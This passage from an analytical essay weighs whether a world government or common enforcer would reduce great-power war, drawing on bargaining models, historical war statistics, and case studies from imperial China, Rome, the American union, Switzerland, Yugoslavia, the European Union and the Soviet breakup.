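A common enforcer helps most when states expect a large, rapid shift in power and still think they could win a war with bearable losses, because nothing else in the models reliably makes the rising state's promises credible. It helps less when wars would come mainly from secrets or from leaders who gain by fighting, since both could continue under a common government. If every great power can already destroy any attacker, an enforcer could prevent little except wars caused by accident or misjudgement, and a struggle to control it could start a new kind of war.

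The risk of war also depends heavily on how the union is built. In the models, the risk is lower if the union takes over military power in small steps, guarantees a good share to whoever loses an election, and leaves members able to defend themselves until they have seen the enforcer act fairly against a strong state. The risk is highest if the union asks great powers to disarm all at once and trust a new authority. But an authority may be too weak to enforce anything against members that can still defend themselves.

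The rising state also has to agree to be bound before it becomes dominant, when both sides may be unsure which of them is rising. In the preventive-war example, B does better with a binding promise than without one, getting 4 instead of 3, but only while A might attack. After the shift in power, B can take almost everything without a war and has no reason to accept an enforcer.

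## How often great powers fight, and whether one dominant state prevents it

Bargaining models explain why states fight but not how often, so the risk that a world polity would have to reduce can be estimated only from the historical record. The political scientist Jack Levy compiled the standard list of great-power wars, which covers 1495 to 1975. *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815* (Levy 1994) treats a state as a great power if it plays a major part in international security, is militarily strong compared with other states and can use force beyond its own territory. A great-power war must have at least one such state on each side and an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year.

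Joshua Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3* reprints the whole list of 119 wars, 64 of which were between great powers. The table sorts those 64 by starting date and counts only deaths in the great powers' own forces.

| Period | Great-power wars | Battle deaths | Deadliest war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1495–1599 | 27 | 0.9 million | Ottoman War of 1537–47 (97,000) |
| 1600–1699 | 17 | 3.8 million | Last phase of the Thirty Years' War (1.2 million) |
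| 1700–1799 | 10 | 3.5 million | War of the Spanish Succession (1.3 million) |
| 1800–1899 | 5 | 2.3 million | Napoleonic Wars (1.9 million) |
| 1900–1975 | 5 | 21.7 million | Second World War (12.9 million) |

Great-power wars have become much rarer and much deadlier. By Goldstein's count, only three years between 1511 and 1606 were free of them. Yet the 27 wars that began before 1600 together killed fewer of the great powers' soldiers than the Seven Years' War of 1755–63. Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, finds an average of about one great-power war a decade over five centuries, but only three in the twentieth century.

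These counts depend on which states qualify as great powers. Levy leaves the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 out of the 64 because he counts Japan as a great power only from 1905. He includes the Korean War of 1950–53, in which Chinese and American troops fought each other, because he counts China from 1949. If China was not a great power in 1950, the present peace dates from 1945 instead of 1953.

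The rate also depends on how large a war has to be to count. Nine great-power wars began between 1800 and 1945, a rate of about 6% a year. But great powers have lost a million or more soldiers in only five wars since 1495, a rate of about 1% a year. A world polity would exist mainly to prevent wars of that size, so 1% is probably the better estimate of yearly risk for the break-even calculation, although five wars are too few to estimate it precisely.

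### Why averages of war deaths mislead

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, uses people's heights to explain why the average death toll of wars is hard to estimate. Heights stay close to their average, and even the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, was only about 1.6 times as tall as a typical American. If American heights varied the way war deaths do, with the same average of 1.7 metres, about 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring them one by one would meet long runs of tiny people and settle on a low average, until a single giant raised it sharply.

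Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because extreme cases are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Clauset, a computer scientist, finds that large wars fit a power law, in which the chance that a war kills x people is proportional to x^(−α). For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he estimates α at 1.53. The chance that a war exceeds x deaths then falls as x^(−0.53), so about 30% of wars that reach 10,000 deaths also reach 100,000, and about 30% of those reach a million.

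When α is below 2, the average of a power law is infinite in theory. In practice, the average of any set of wars depends mostly on whether the set includes a very large war. The median war among Levy's 64 killed about 36,000 of the great powers' soldiers, but the average is about 500,000. Without the two world wars, the average drops to about 185,000.

The true average death toll of wars can't be infinite, because no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, built this limit into a model of 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. After adjusting for the growth of world population, they estimated that the true average for large conflicts is about two to three times the recorded average. The recorded average is too low because a war as large as the largest possible one has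 probably not happened yet.

A quiet period is weak evidence of safety. A world with few wars but a small chance of an enormous one can look peaceful for generations and still be more dangerous than a world of constant small wars.

### Whether the long peace is a real change

The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the period since 1945 the "long peace". In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker presented it as part of a decline in almost every kind of violence. The idea spread beyond universities, and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs quotes Barack Obama telling the United Nations in 2016 that people now took it for granted that great powers no longer fight world wars. Pinker gives strong states much of the credit for the fall in everyday violence, as Hobbes would have, but the peace among great powers came about with no state above them.

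Pinker measures war deaths as a share of the world population at the time, which greatly changes how wars compare. On Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million people (estimates range from 8 to 36 million), equivalent to about 390 million in the world of 2015. The Second World War killed about 73 million, equivalent to about 230 million, so the rebellion looks much worse by this measure. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that a larger population in Canada makes a war in Yemen bloodier. Population has also grown so much that the method nearly always shows a decline. Still, it is the right measure of a random person's chance of dying in a war.

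Without that adjustment, Cirillo and Taleb found that conflicts with at least 5 million casualties came on average 93 years apart. The gaps typically varied by more than a century, so several decades without such a conflict are very weak evidence that they have become rarer. They also found no trend in the number of large wars over the past 500 years.

Clauset's test, first published in 2018, used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War data. He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

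To see whether luck could explain the drop, Clauset simulated many alternative histories. He kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes, so the underlying danger stayed constant. About 62% of these histories contained a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars. If the danger is constant, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century.

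Clauset then extended the post-war pattern into the future to see how long the peace would have to last before it counted as a trend rather than luck. By the usual statistical standard, it would have to last about another century after 2003. In an interview in Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gives a range of 100 to 140 years and says a model with more information, such as who was fighting and why, might shorten that time.

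Clauset's large wars include ones between smaller states, such as Iran and Iraq. Levy's list separates great powers from the rest, so a simple calculation with it gives a more definite answer about how often they fight. If the chance of a new great-power war had stayed at 6% a year, the chance of none in the 76 years since 1950 would be about 1%. But wars in which great powers lose a million soldiers occurred only about once every 90 years before 1945, and at that rate the chance of none in the 81 years since is about 40%.

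The 1% is probably too low, because great-power wars tend to come in clusters, and the nineteenth century also had long gaps, from 1815 to 1853 and from 1871 to 1914. Great powers still probably fight less often than they used to, but the numbers alone don't show whether the risk of a gigantic war has fallen. *Is War in Decline* (2025), a survey of the research, concludes that great-power wars have declined since 1945 but that war in general may not have.

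The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was more pessimistic. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he measured how often states used force against each other, relative to the number of pairs of states that could realistically fight. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast (reprinted in Social Science Space, 2023) that he had wanted Pinker to be right. He tested three meanings of "decline" and found only one decline, at the end of the Cold War. Before that, warfare may even have been increasing. Clauset warns that dividing by all pairs of states tends to create a false decline, because pairs multiply much faster than states do. Braumoeller's narrower set of pairs reduces this bias, but any that remains makes his failure to find an earlier decline somewhat more striking.

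Researchers don't agree on the data either. The Dupuy Institute's *The Decline of Conventional War* (2023) compares the Correlates of War with a rival dataset, Mars. In Mars, battle deaths per head of world population were more than twice as high in the nineteenth century as after 1950, while in the Correlates of War they were the same in both periods.

If there was a break, its date is also uncertain. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists dates proposed in earlier studies, including the 1830s, 1910, 1950, 1965 and 1994. A statistical paper, *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (February 2026), reports that 1950 is the most likely date for a break in battle deaths, with 1939 and 1965 also plausible. Sixteen researchers were still debating whether war has declined in *Is the decline of war a delusion?* (Gartzke, Spagat and colleagues, June 2025). *The Scourge of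 War* (2026) notes that armed conflict around the world has been rising again.

### Dominance, decline and power transitions

One possible reason for fewer great-power wars is that one state has been strong enough to discourage them. Theories of hegemonic stability hold that a dominant state keeps the peace and that its decline leads to war.

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out the best-known version, power transition theory, in *World Politics* (1958). He argued that peace is more likely when one state is far ahead, because its rivals can't win and it has little need to fight. War becomes more likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing order grows almost as strong as the leader, because it can then hope to change that order by force. Many realists thought nearly the opposite, that roughly equal power kept the peace because neither side could expect an easy victory.

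Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) added an explanation of why leading states decline. The winner of a great war sets up an international order that suits it. Defending that order becomes more expensive over time, while the technology and methods that made the leader strong spread to other states. Eventually the order's rules no longer match the distribution of power, and the result has usually been another great war.

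The mismatch that worried Gilpin also raises the risk of war in Powell's 1996 bargaining model. But a shift in power need not lead to war. The American Prospect's *How does unipolarity effect the likelihood of war?* points out that the declining state can concede more in each dispute. If the shift is large and fast enough to cause a preventive war, the declining leader starts it, whereas Organski mainly feared that the challenger would.

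The historical record is mixed. Germany's rise before 1914 fits the theory quite well. The United States overtook Britain at about the same time without a war. The theory's supporters explain this by saying the Americans were broadly content with the British order. That may be true, but it is much easier to judge how content a rising state was once we know whether it fought.

In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow tested power transition theory on wars since 1648 and found no support for it. In his data, rising and dominant states went to war far more often for standing than for security or material gain. If he is right, a world polity would have to satisfy former great powers' wish for status, which Wendt thought could never be fully met.

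Goldstein instead looked for a regular cycle, and found that the worst great-power wars came about 50 years apart from roughly 1600 to 1918. But the Second World War, the largest on record, broke out only 21 years after the First ended, so the cycle is not much use for predicting the next such war.

### One superpower

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States far stronger than any other state. Waltz and other realists expected new great powers to emerge soon and restore the balance. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that American dominance would last for decades and that it favoured peace. No other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so none was likely to start one. The United States could also calm disputes among the next strongest states, because everyone would know that the side it joined would win. Wohlforth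 thought the main danger was that the United States would disengage.

Monteiro accepts that this rules out war between great powers, but he thinks Wohlforth overlooked the effect on weaker states. During the Cold War, a small state threatened by one superpower could turn to the other. Under unipolarity it has no such protector. If it distrusts the United States, it may build stronger weapons to protect itself, and the United States may attack to stop it. This can happen even if the United States only wants to preserve the existing order, because other states can't be sure that it will always want that.

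An American attempt to change the order would be even more alarming. If the United States withdrew, the states just below it might fight one another. Monteiro therefore expects some kind of war under each strategy available to a dominant state.

His figures start in 1816 and use the Correlates of War list. A "great-power year" is one year for one great power, so two great powers over ten years make twenty.

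| Period | Share of great-power years at war | New wars per 100 great-power years |
|---|---|---|
| Several great powers, 1816–1945 | 18% | 4.2 |
| Two great powers, 1946–1989 | 16% | 3.4 |
| One great power, 1990–2011 | 59% | 18.2 |

The last row covers the American wars over Kuwait (1991) and Kosovo (1999) and in Afghanistan (from 2001) and Iraq (from 2003). The first two decades of unipolarity made up less than 10% of American history but more than 25% of the country's time at war.

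These numbers are strong evidence against the claim that dominance brings peace in general, but they exaggerate the increase in time at war. The earlier rows average great powers that fought often with others that fought less, while the last row contains only the United States. Thirteen of the 14 years at war between 1946 and 1989 seem to be years when the United States was fighting in Korea or Vietnam, which would put it at war for about 30% of the Cold War. On that comparison, its share of time at war roughly doubled after 1989, rather than nearly quadrupling as in the table.

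Years at war also don't measure deaths. By Levy's figures, great powers lost 955,000 soldiers in Korea, and none of the American wars after 1989 cost a great power anything close to that many. Monteiro mentions the argument that wars have become less lethal but doubts anyone can show that unipolarity is the reason. Part of the explanation may be that the United States chose to build expensive forces designed to keep casualties low.

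Both men were reasoning from a single case, and Monteiro himself says that the period is too short for a proper test. The period may also be over, as some now describe a world with two or more great powers. Brooks (2023) disagrees in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, arguing that the United States is still safely ahead of China and that other countries still cannot match its power by allying against it. If the world does now have more than one great power, Wohlforth's argument no longer applies, and the older worry about a rising challenger returns.

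### Nuclear deterrence as a rival explanation

Nuclear deterrence could explain much of the long peace without any dominant state. It fits the dates better than unipolarity does, because great powers stopped fighting in 1945 or 1953, depending on whether the Korean War counts, and unipolarity began only around 1990. It also fits the record of who fought whom. In the Korean War, the only great-power war on Levy's list after 1945, the United States fought China, which did not yet have the bomb. All four of the American wars that Monteiro counts were also against states without nuclear weapons.

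Nuclear deterrence can't be the only reason great powers fight less often, because the number of great-power wars per century had already fallen from 27 to 5 before nuclear weapons existed. *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025) retested Levy's data for Western Europe and found a sustained decline that began well before 1945. Nuclear-armed states can also still fight each other, as India and Pakistan did in a limited war in 1999.

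Monteiro also cites a 2006 argument that the United States had a chance of destroying Russia's nuclear forces in a surprise attack. If this was right, Russia's ability to strike back was in doubt for some years, yet the United States did not attack. The risk that some Russian weapons would survive may have deterred American leaders, or they may have had no wish to fight Russia, which would help to explain the peace without deterrence.

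The older decline had made great-power wars rarer, but the wars that remained grew deadlier, so it doesn't obviously explain why there has been no giant war since the Second World War. Deterrence might explain it, most plausibly by strengthening an existing trend and doing most to prevent the largest wars. But there have been so few of those wars that luck could have produced the same result.

Monteiro, in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, considers nuclear deterrence and American dominance together. He thinks that in a nuclear world American dominance could last for a long time, provided that the United States stays militarily engaged and accommodates the economic growth of competitors such as China. He thinks it would also bring frequent smaller wars.

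The great advantage of deterrence over world unity is that it already exists and needs no risky transition. Its weakness is the size of the war that would follow if it failed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that deterrence cut the yearly chance of a great war from 1% to 0.2% but raised the likely death toll from 20 million to 500 million. Wars would be five times rarer, but expected deaths would rise from 200,000 to 1 million a year. Deterrence could therefore produce a long peace and still make the world more dangerous.

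If a world polity succeeded in abolishing nuclear weapons, it would remove the danger of nuclear war, but also what may be the main restraint on its strongest members. If those members kept their nuclear weapons, a civil war within the polity could be nuclear.

### What a dominant state can show about a world state

The American case is useful evidence about transition risk. European states repeatedly fought would-be conquerors such as Napoleon, and many realists expected other states to react similarly to American dominance, or at least to form a rival alliance. Two decades of unipolarity passed without a great-power war, so one state can evidently gain an enormous lead without provoking the others to attack.

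But the United States did not try to govern Russia or China. Both kept their governments, armies and nuclear weapons, so they could tolerate an American lead without risking their survival. Under a world state, they would have to give up much of that independence and military power. Their restraint after 1990 is therefore weak evidence about how they would respond to a bid for world government, especially one that began with disarmament.

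It is also hard to say how far Monteiro's account of these wars would apply to a world state. The wars he describes come about largely because weak states can't trust the dominant one and have no protector or court to turn to. A world state with fair courts and a real share of power for its weaker members might remove much of that distrust. One that ruled its provinces from a distant capital could have the same quarrels with them that the United States had with Iraq. A dominant state can also lose interest in a region and leave, as Monteiro says the United States largely did in Africa after 1994, whereas a world state that left a region would no longer govern it.

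Wohlforth's reasoning should in principle apply even more strongly to a world state that had disarmed its members, because nobody could doubt who would win a war between them. But rebels within countries often fight governments far stronger than they are. We cannot tell from American dominance over other states how often that would happen under a world government.

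## Wars inside empires and federations

Empires and federations are better evidence about a world state than American dominance is, because in them one authority actually replaced several. They are still imperfect models of such a state, if only because they all had neighbours.

### China and Europe

China and western Europe cover about the same area, but China was often united and Europe rarely was. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, count 1,008 years between AD 0 and 1800 in which a single government ruled China. After the fall of Rome, nobody kept a large part of Europe united for more than a few decades. The number of European states grew from 37 in the year 600 to 114 in 1300.

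Ko and colleagues think the difference came largely from the direction of outside threats. In their model, a region is a line of length 1. Each government chooses a capital and an army, and the army loses strength in proportion to the square of its distance from the capital. If the loss is 4 times that square, an empire with its capital in the middle loses 4 × 0.5² = 1 unit of strength at each end. Two states with capitals each 0.25 from an end lose only 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 units at the frontiers they guard. Enemies on several sides therefore favour separate states. Europe had Vikings to the north, Magyars to the east and Arabs to the south. China's main enemies were nomads from the northern steppe, and an empire could spend the whole region's taxes on that one frontier.

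In the model, a region without outside enemies needs no army if one empire rules it, but two states there would still arm against each other. Tax records fit this, since in 1750 European governments collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person and China's collected about 12. A world government could save military spending in the same way. But the main version of the model leaves out attempts to seize the empire or break away from it, so it can't show whether an empire without outside enemies would stay at peace.

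The nomads may even have helped to hold China together. Ko and colleagues compared 203 decades between 220 BC and 1839. A nomad attack slightly lowered the chance that China was united in the same decade, but over the long run each extra attack per decade was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point increase in the chance of unity. The result held after they controlled for droughts, floods and cold. They accept that other factors also mattered, such as the examinations that selected China's officials. If they are right, a world polity would lack one of the pressures that kept reuniting China.

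Dincecco and Wang (2018), in *Violent Conflict and Political Development Over the Long Run*, list 856 land conflicts in Europe between 1000 and 1799, most of them between rival states, and 1,468 in China. More than 65% of the Chinese conflicts were rebellions or civil wars, and more than 80% of the others were against nomads. That leaves at most about 100 conflicts between China and other foreign enemies. Unity seems to have nearly eliminated war between rival states. But it came with at least 950 internal conflicts, more than all the conflicts listed for Europe.

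The totals are less trustworthy than the proportions. The European list relies on reference works by two military historians, while the Chinese list relies on a catalogue from a military academy in Nanjing, whose compilers may have recorded small revolts more thoroughly. *Why Didn't China Give Birth to Democracy?*, a post on the blog The Scholar's Stage, also objects that categories made for Western history sometimes fit China badly.

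These lists also don't show how many people died. Ko and colleagues find that in the centuries before 1750, five Chinese wars had estimated death tolls above 5 million, compared with only two European wars. Europe fought constantly, but its wars rarely brought down a whole society, whereas the worst Chinese wars involved the collapse of an empire. Nomads, or generals of nomadic origin, took part in these Chinese wars, and the Mongol conquest was clearly an invasion. A world state could not be invaded, so its record might be better than China's.

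Dincecco and Wang add a political drawback of unity. European nobles and merchants could threaten to move to a neighbouring state, which helped them win parliaments in return for taxes. Chinese elites could not make this threat. When revolts broke out, emperors tended to strengthen their control, and the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) placed many of its 500 or more garrisons in districts prone to rebellion. A united government that protects itself against internal war in this way also becomes harder to resist if it turns tyrannical.

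### The Taiping war

The Taiping Rebellion, probably the deadliest internal war in history, broke out after China had overcome the threat from the steppe. The Qing dynasty conquered the last great nomad empire in 1755, and Ko and colleagues note that Qing military spending fell steadily in real terms from then until the 1850s.

In 1850 a religious movement in the south rose against the dynasty. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations and believed he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers, the Taiping, took Nanjing in 1853 and ruled much of the lower Yangzi valley from there until 1864, with their own government and army. They wanted to rule the whole empire, not to restore the independence of an old kingdom, so their war was closer to the struggle for central power that Waltz feared than to a secession.

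Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, gives 20 to 30 million deaths as the most widely accepted range. The Los Angeles Review of Books' review *What Remains by Tobie Meyer-Fong* uses the top of that range and includes deaths from suicide, famine and disease. The figure of 70 million in Naked Capitalism's *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018) comes from work the Chinese historian Cao Shuji published in 2001.

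Nobody counted the dead, so historians have to compare population figures from before and after the war. Suppose a district had 500,000 people in 1850 and 300,000 in 1865. Some of the missing 200,000 died, but others fled, or stayed and went uncounted. A historian who thinks the district would have grown to 550,000 without the war may put the loss at 250,000, which includes people who were never born. Official figures can also be far too low. They had China's population falling from over 50 million to 7 million in the third century, but the state had lost track of many people, and Cao estimates the population at the end of that century at 23 million.

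Even 20 million deaths would put the Taiping war on the scale of the First World War, so a war inside one country can be as deadly as one between great powers. But this doesn't show that unity made China more violent. Rapid population growth and the Qing's defeat by Britain in 1842 may have contributed to the war, and a China divided into several states might have fought just as much. The Taiping war also happened in a world of separate great powers, so keeping the world divided doesn't prevent such wars. If their yearly risk is the same with or without a world polity, it cancels out of the break-even calculation.

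Unity could still raise that risk. Dincecco and Wang mention the argument that a central government makes larger revolts possible because it gives people in distant places the same opponent. An empire without serious enemies may also neglect its army, as the Qing did. A world state with only a small force would be less able to oppress people, but a rebellion could grow very large before the state responded.

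The Qing survived the Taiping revolt partly by asking local landowners for money and giving their sons better chances of entering the civil service in return. It also let provincial leaders raise their own armies. Britain and France, which had fought the Qing between 1856 and 1860, then helped it against the Taiping. A world state could not get outside help against a revolt, though no outsider could attack it during one either.

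### Rome's peace and its armies

Rome is the clearest European example of great powers coming under one rule. In the third century BC, Carthage, Macedon and the Greek kingdoms of Egypt and Syria were strong states that fought major wars. Rome had conquered them all by 30 BC, and they never fought each other again. The conquests took more than two centuries and ended in nearly two decades of intermittent civil war among Roman generals.

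After that, the Mediterranean was mostly at peace until AD 235. Rival generals fought large civil wars for the throne in 69 and from 193 to 197, or about one every 130 years, which is a yearly risk of about 0.8%. Nobody knows how many people died in either war. Revolts were a separate danger. The Roman historian Cassius Dio wrote that 580,000 Jewish men died in fighting during the revolt of 132–135, but ancient casualty figures are often unreliable.

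In the next 50 years Rome had more than 20 emperors, and most of them died violently. For part of that time the empire split into three. The legions had often made emperors before, but now the frontiers were under heavier attack. Ko and colleagues stress the growing threats from several directions along a very long border, including from Persia and the Germanic peoples. An emperor could not be everywhere, so he had to trust distant generals with large armies. If such a general won a battle, his troops might proclaim him emperor, and he then had to march on his rival or wait to be attacked.

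Diocletian, who restored order after 284, divided the government among four rulers with their own capitals near the frontiers. The arrangement held while he ruled. After he retired in 305, his successors fought one another until only Constantine was left in 324. Ko and colleagues conclude more generally that empires with several military centres of similar strength either behaved like separate states or broke up into them.

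This danger applies to the looser kind of world federation, in which former great powers keep their armies as regional commands. A world state would have no foreign enemy like Persia, so it would not need huge frontier armies, and a modern capital can send orders to distant forces immediately. But commanders could still disagree about whose orders to obey.

### The American union

A union that states join by consent might avoid some of these problems. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), Deudney argues that the United States between 1787 and 1861 was neither a state, because it had no monopoly on legitimate force, nor an ordinary state system, because its members had too little freedom. He calls this "negarchy", an order in which the parts can check one another.

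The American founders wanted to avoid both war between the states and despotism. They thought that if the thirteen states stayed separate, they would probably fight as European states did. War would lead each state to keep a permanent army, which its rulers could then use against their own people. But a single strong government could also misuse its army. The constitution therefore gave the union enough power to prevent wars between the states and tried to leave it too weak to become despotic.

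Control of weapons was a large part of the design. James Madison, who had a leading role in drafting the constitution, calculated in 1788 that the country could support a federal army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, while the states' militias would have nearly half a million. Congress had the power to declare war and the president commanded the forces, so neither could easily start a war alone. Each state also had an equal vote in the Senate, whatever its population, which let smaller states block laws that threatened them.

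These checks worked only while the main groups of states were roughly balanced. From 1820 Congress tried to keep the number of free and slave states equal, so that neither side could control the Senate. Every new territory threatened to upset this balance. Northern supporters of the union opposed most plans to enlarge the country, while many southerners who denied that it was one nation wanted to extend it as far as possible. By 1860 there were 18 free states and 15 slave states, and Abraham Lincoln won the presidency with almost no southern votes.

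The crisis that followed looks much like the commitment problem in the bargaining models. Lincoln promised not to touch slavery where it already existed. In early 1861 Congress approved a constitutional amendment to protect it permanently, but too few states ratified it. Southern leaders expected to keep losing power and did not believe that future northern majorities would respect such promises. The two sides also disagreed about who was sovereign. Southerners such as John Calhoun had long argued that the people of each state were, while northern nationalists thought the American people as a whole were. No court had both the authority and the force to settle this peacefully.

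The states that seceded in the American Civil War already had governments and militias, which were meant to guard against federal despotism but also helped them fight. Between 620,000 and 750,000 soldiers died, or about 2% of the population. The war ended slavery in the United States, so avoiding it would not simply have been a gain. The war also made the union much more like an ordinary state.

Deudney still sees the early union as a model for controlling nuclear weapons. He thinks a world government could be weaker than any existing state because it would have no foreign enemies. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, replies that a world government without a monopoly on the weapons of major war could not make a nuclear power obey, which would eventually lead to war or the government's collapse. The American record supports Craig on the danger of leaving members with armies, though the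 early union kept the peace among its members for over 70 years. A reviewer of Deudney's later book, in *The Long View*, thinks the union differed only in degree from the Europe of the great-power congresses after 1815, which also had long periods of peace.

The thirteen states were also unusually easy to unite. They shared the wartime bond that Niebuhr pointed to, most of their leaders spoke the same language, and British and Spanish territory nearby gave them a reason to stay together. None of them was a great power. States that agree to unite probably already trust one another, so peace among them is weaker evidence of how union would affect enemies.

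Even apart from these problems, the American case gives only a very uncertain estimate of c, the yearly risk of internal war. One great civil war in the 237 years since 1789 is a rate of about 0.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01% to about 2.4%. If the yearly risk of great-power war (h) is 1%, a c of 0.4% would make union worth a transition risk of up to 45% over a century. At the upper end of the interval, no transition risk would be worth taking.

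### Switzerland and Yugoslavia

Other unions have ended very differently, even where their members had forces of their own.

| Union | Forces that members controlled | Internal war | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | State militias | 1861–65 | 620,000–750,000 soldiers |
| Switzerland | Cantons' troops | November 1847 | 100 |
| Yugoslavia | Republics' territorial defence forces | 1991–99 | 130,000–140,000 |
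| Soviet Union | Almost none | Several local wars, most of them after 1991 | Probably over 100,000 |
| European Union | Full national armies | None | None |

Switzerland in 1847 was a loose league of small states called cantons. Protestant and Catholic cantons had fought each other several times since the Reformation. When liberals, mostly in Protestant cantons, pushed for a stronger central government, seven conservative Catholic cantons formed a defensive alliance. The league's assembly ordered them to dissolve it, and they refused. The league's army was larger, and its general, Guillaume-Henri Dufour, told his troops to spare prisoners and the wounded. He won in less than a month. The Swiss adopted a federal constitution the next year and have not had a civil war since. The constitution, partly modeled on the American one, let the defeated cantons keep much of their self-government.

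The winners' restraint probably helped, because it gave the losers less reason to fight again. It probably also helped that language did not divide the two sides. Most of the rebel cantons spoke German, but two had French-speaking majorities, and both languages were common on the other side. The war ended before Austria or France could intervene. It was also very small, and the losers were not giving up anything like great-power status.

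In Yugoslavia the common army contributed to the conflict. After the long-time ruler Tito died in 1980, the eight members of a presidency shared power, an arrangement meant to prevent any of the federation's six republics from dominating. By 1990 the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević controlled four of the eight votes, enough to block any decision, and the federal army increasingly took Serbia's side.

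Yugoslavia's republics had their own defence forces because Tito had feared a Soviet invasion. In 1990 the federal army seized most of their weapons in Croatia and Bosnia, but Slovenia managed to keep a good part of its own. When Slovenia declared independence in 1991, it fought for ten days and lost few people, while the wars in Croatia and Bosnia lasted years. Slovenia also had few Serbs, so Serbia cared less about keeping it, but the difference still shows why states might refuse to disarm before they know who will control the common army. Bosnia's war ended only when NATO sent some 60,000 troops to enforce a settlement, which fits Walter's finding about outside guarantees.

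### The European Union

France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945. In 1951 they and four other countries put their coal and steel, which armies depended on, under a common authority. That arrangement grew into the European Union, and no two members have ever fought each other. Supporters of world federation often cite this as proof that old enemies can unite by consent.

Another explanation for the peace in Western Europe is American protection. NATO predates the coal and steel plan, and American troops in West Germany protected the French from both the Soviet Union and a German revival. Western European states could stop arming against each other because a much stronger ally was guarding all of them. Trade, democracy and nuclear weapons could also have kept the peace.

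These causes are hard to separate because they arrived at about the same time and mostly covered the same countries. Greece and Turkey offer a partial test. Both were in NATO but outside the European Community when Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, and they came close to a full war. NATO therefore seems to have restrained its members less by itself than it did together with the Community, though Greece and Turkey also had a worse quarrel than most European neighbours. The old European rivalries did not return after the Soviet Union collapsed, although some realists had expected them to. But the Americans stayed in Europe, so this does not show what the union could do by itself.

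A common enemy can reduce fighting between states even if they have not united. Research cited by Ko and colleagues found that from 1410 to 1700, the Ottoman threat made wars between eastern European states less frequent. The Soviet threat may have done the same in western Europe.

The European Union has also avoided the kind of dispute over secession that led to the American Civil War, because its treaties let members leave. Britain left in 2020 after years of argument but without fighting. A world polity could offer the same right, which might make great powers more willing to join. But a great power that could leave and rearm whenever it liked would not really be bound, and the others would have to plan for its departure.

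### Conflicts between and within states today

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group, has the best current figures. In 2025 it recorded 65 conflicts with a state on at least one side, the most in any year since its data begin in 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). Thirteen were wars, meaning they caused at least 1,000 battle deaths that year. The table combines figures from that release with others from Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, and Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024), a page last updated in October 2026.

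| | Between states | Within states |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in 2025 | 8 | 57 |
| Battle deaths in 2025 | At least 94,700 | At most about 58,000 |
| Deaths, 1989–2025 | 510,000 | 2.1 million |

Internal conflicts have killed about four times as many people since 1989 as conflicts between states. Both death counts leave out famine and disease, which caused many of the deaths in the Taiping war. They also leave out massacres of civilians, which have killed 1.3 million people since 1989, including 76,500 in 2025, mainly in Sudan.

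The usual pattern reversed in 2025, when the war between Russia and Ukraine alone caused about 62% of battle deaths and the number of conflicts between states doubled in a year. Bartlett (2026) reports in *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* that the Uppsala researchers think this supports the view that the peace maintained by American power is ending. But Therése Pettersson, one of the researchers, told Bartlett that the trend began before the current American administration and that the data can't establish such a cause.

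The long-run figures are a poor basis for forecasts about a world state. Many of the internal wars took place in poor countries with weak governments, while the great powers, which could cause the largest wars between states, did not fight each other. No war within a state since 1989 came close to the scale of a world war, at least in violent deaths. The highest toll in any country was about 800,000, in Rwanda, mostly in the 1994 genocide.

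Death counts for wars within and between states also depend on which groups are classified as states. Israel's war with Hamas in Gaza counts as a conflict within a state, while American and British fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement counts as one between states. Different choices would move thousands of deaths from one category to the other.

### The Soviet breakup and nuclear weapons

Russia and Ukraine both belonged to the Soviet Union until 1991, and they did not fight each other while it lasted. The Soviet constitution described a voluntary federation whose republics could leave, but in practice the Communist Party held it together, and the Red Army had conquered several of its members.

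The Soviet Union broke up far more peacefully than many people had feared. There were wars in Tajikistan and parts of the Caucasus, but none between the largest republics. This was largely because Russia, by far the strongest republic, also wanted to leave. Its president, Boris Yeltsin, was competing for power with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and accepted the existing borders between the republics. In Yugoslavia, the largest republic, Serbia, tried to change the borders by force.

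The peace between Russia and Ukraine did not last. The war that followed Russia's 2022 invasion counts as a war between states, but it is also partly a delayed war over the end of the Soviet Union. Supporters of world government could say that it happened because the union ended. Opponents could reply that unions do end, and that the war came when the former ruling power tried to regain what it had lost. Both are right, so it is hard to decide whether such a war belongs under h or c.

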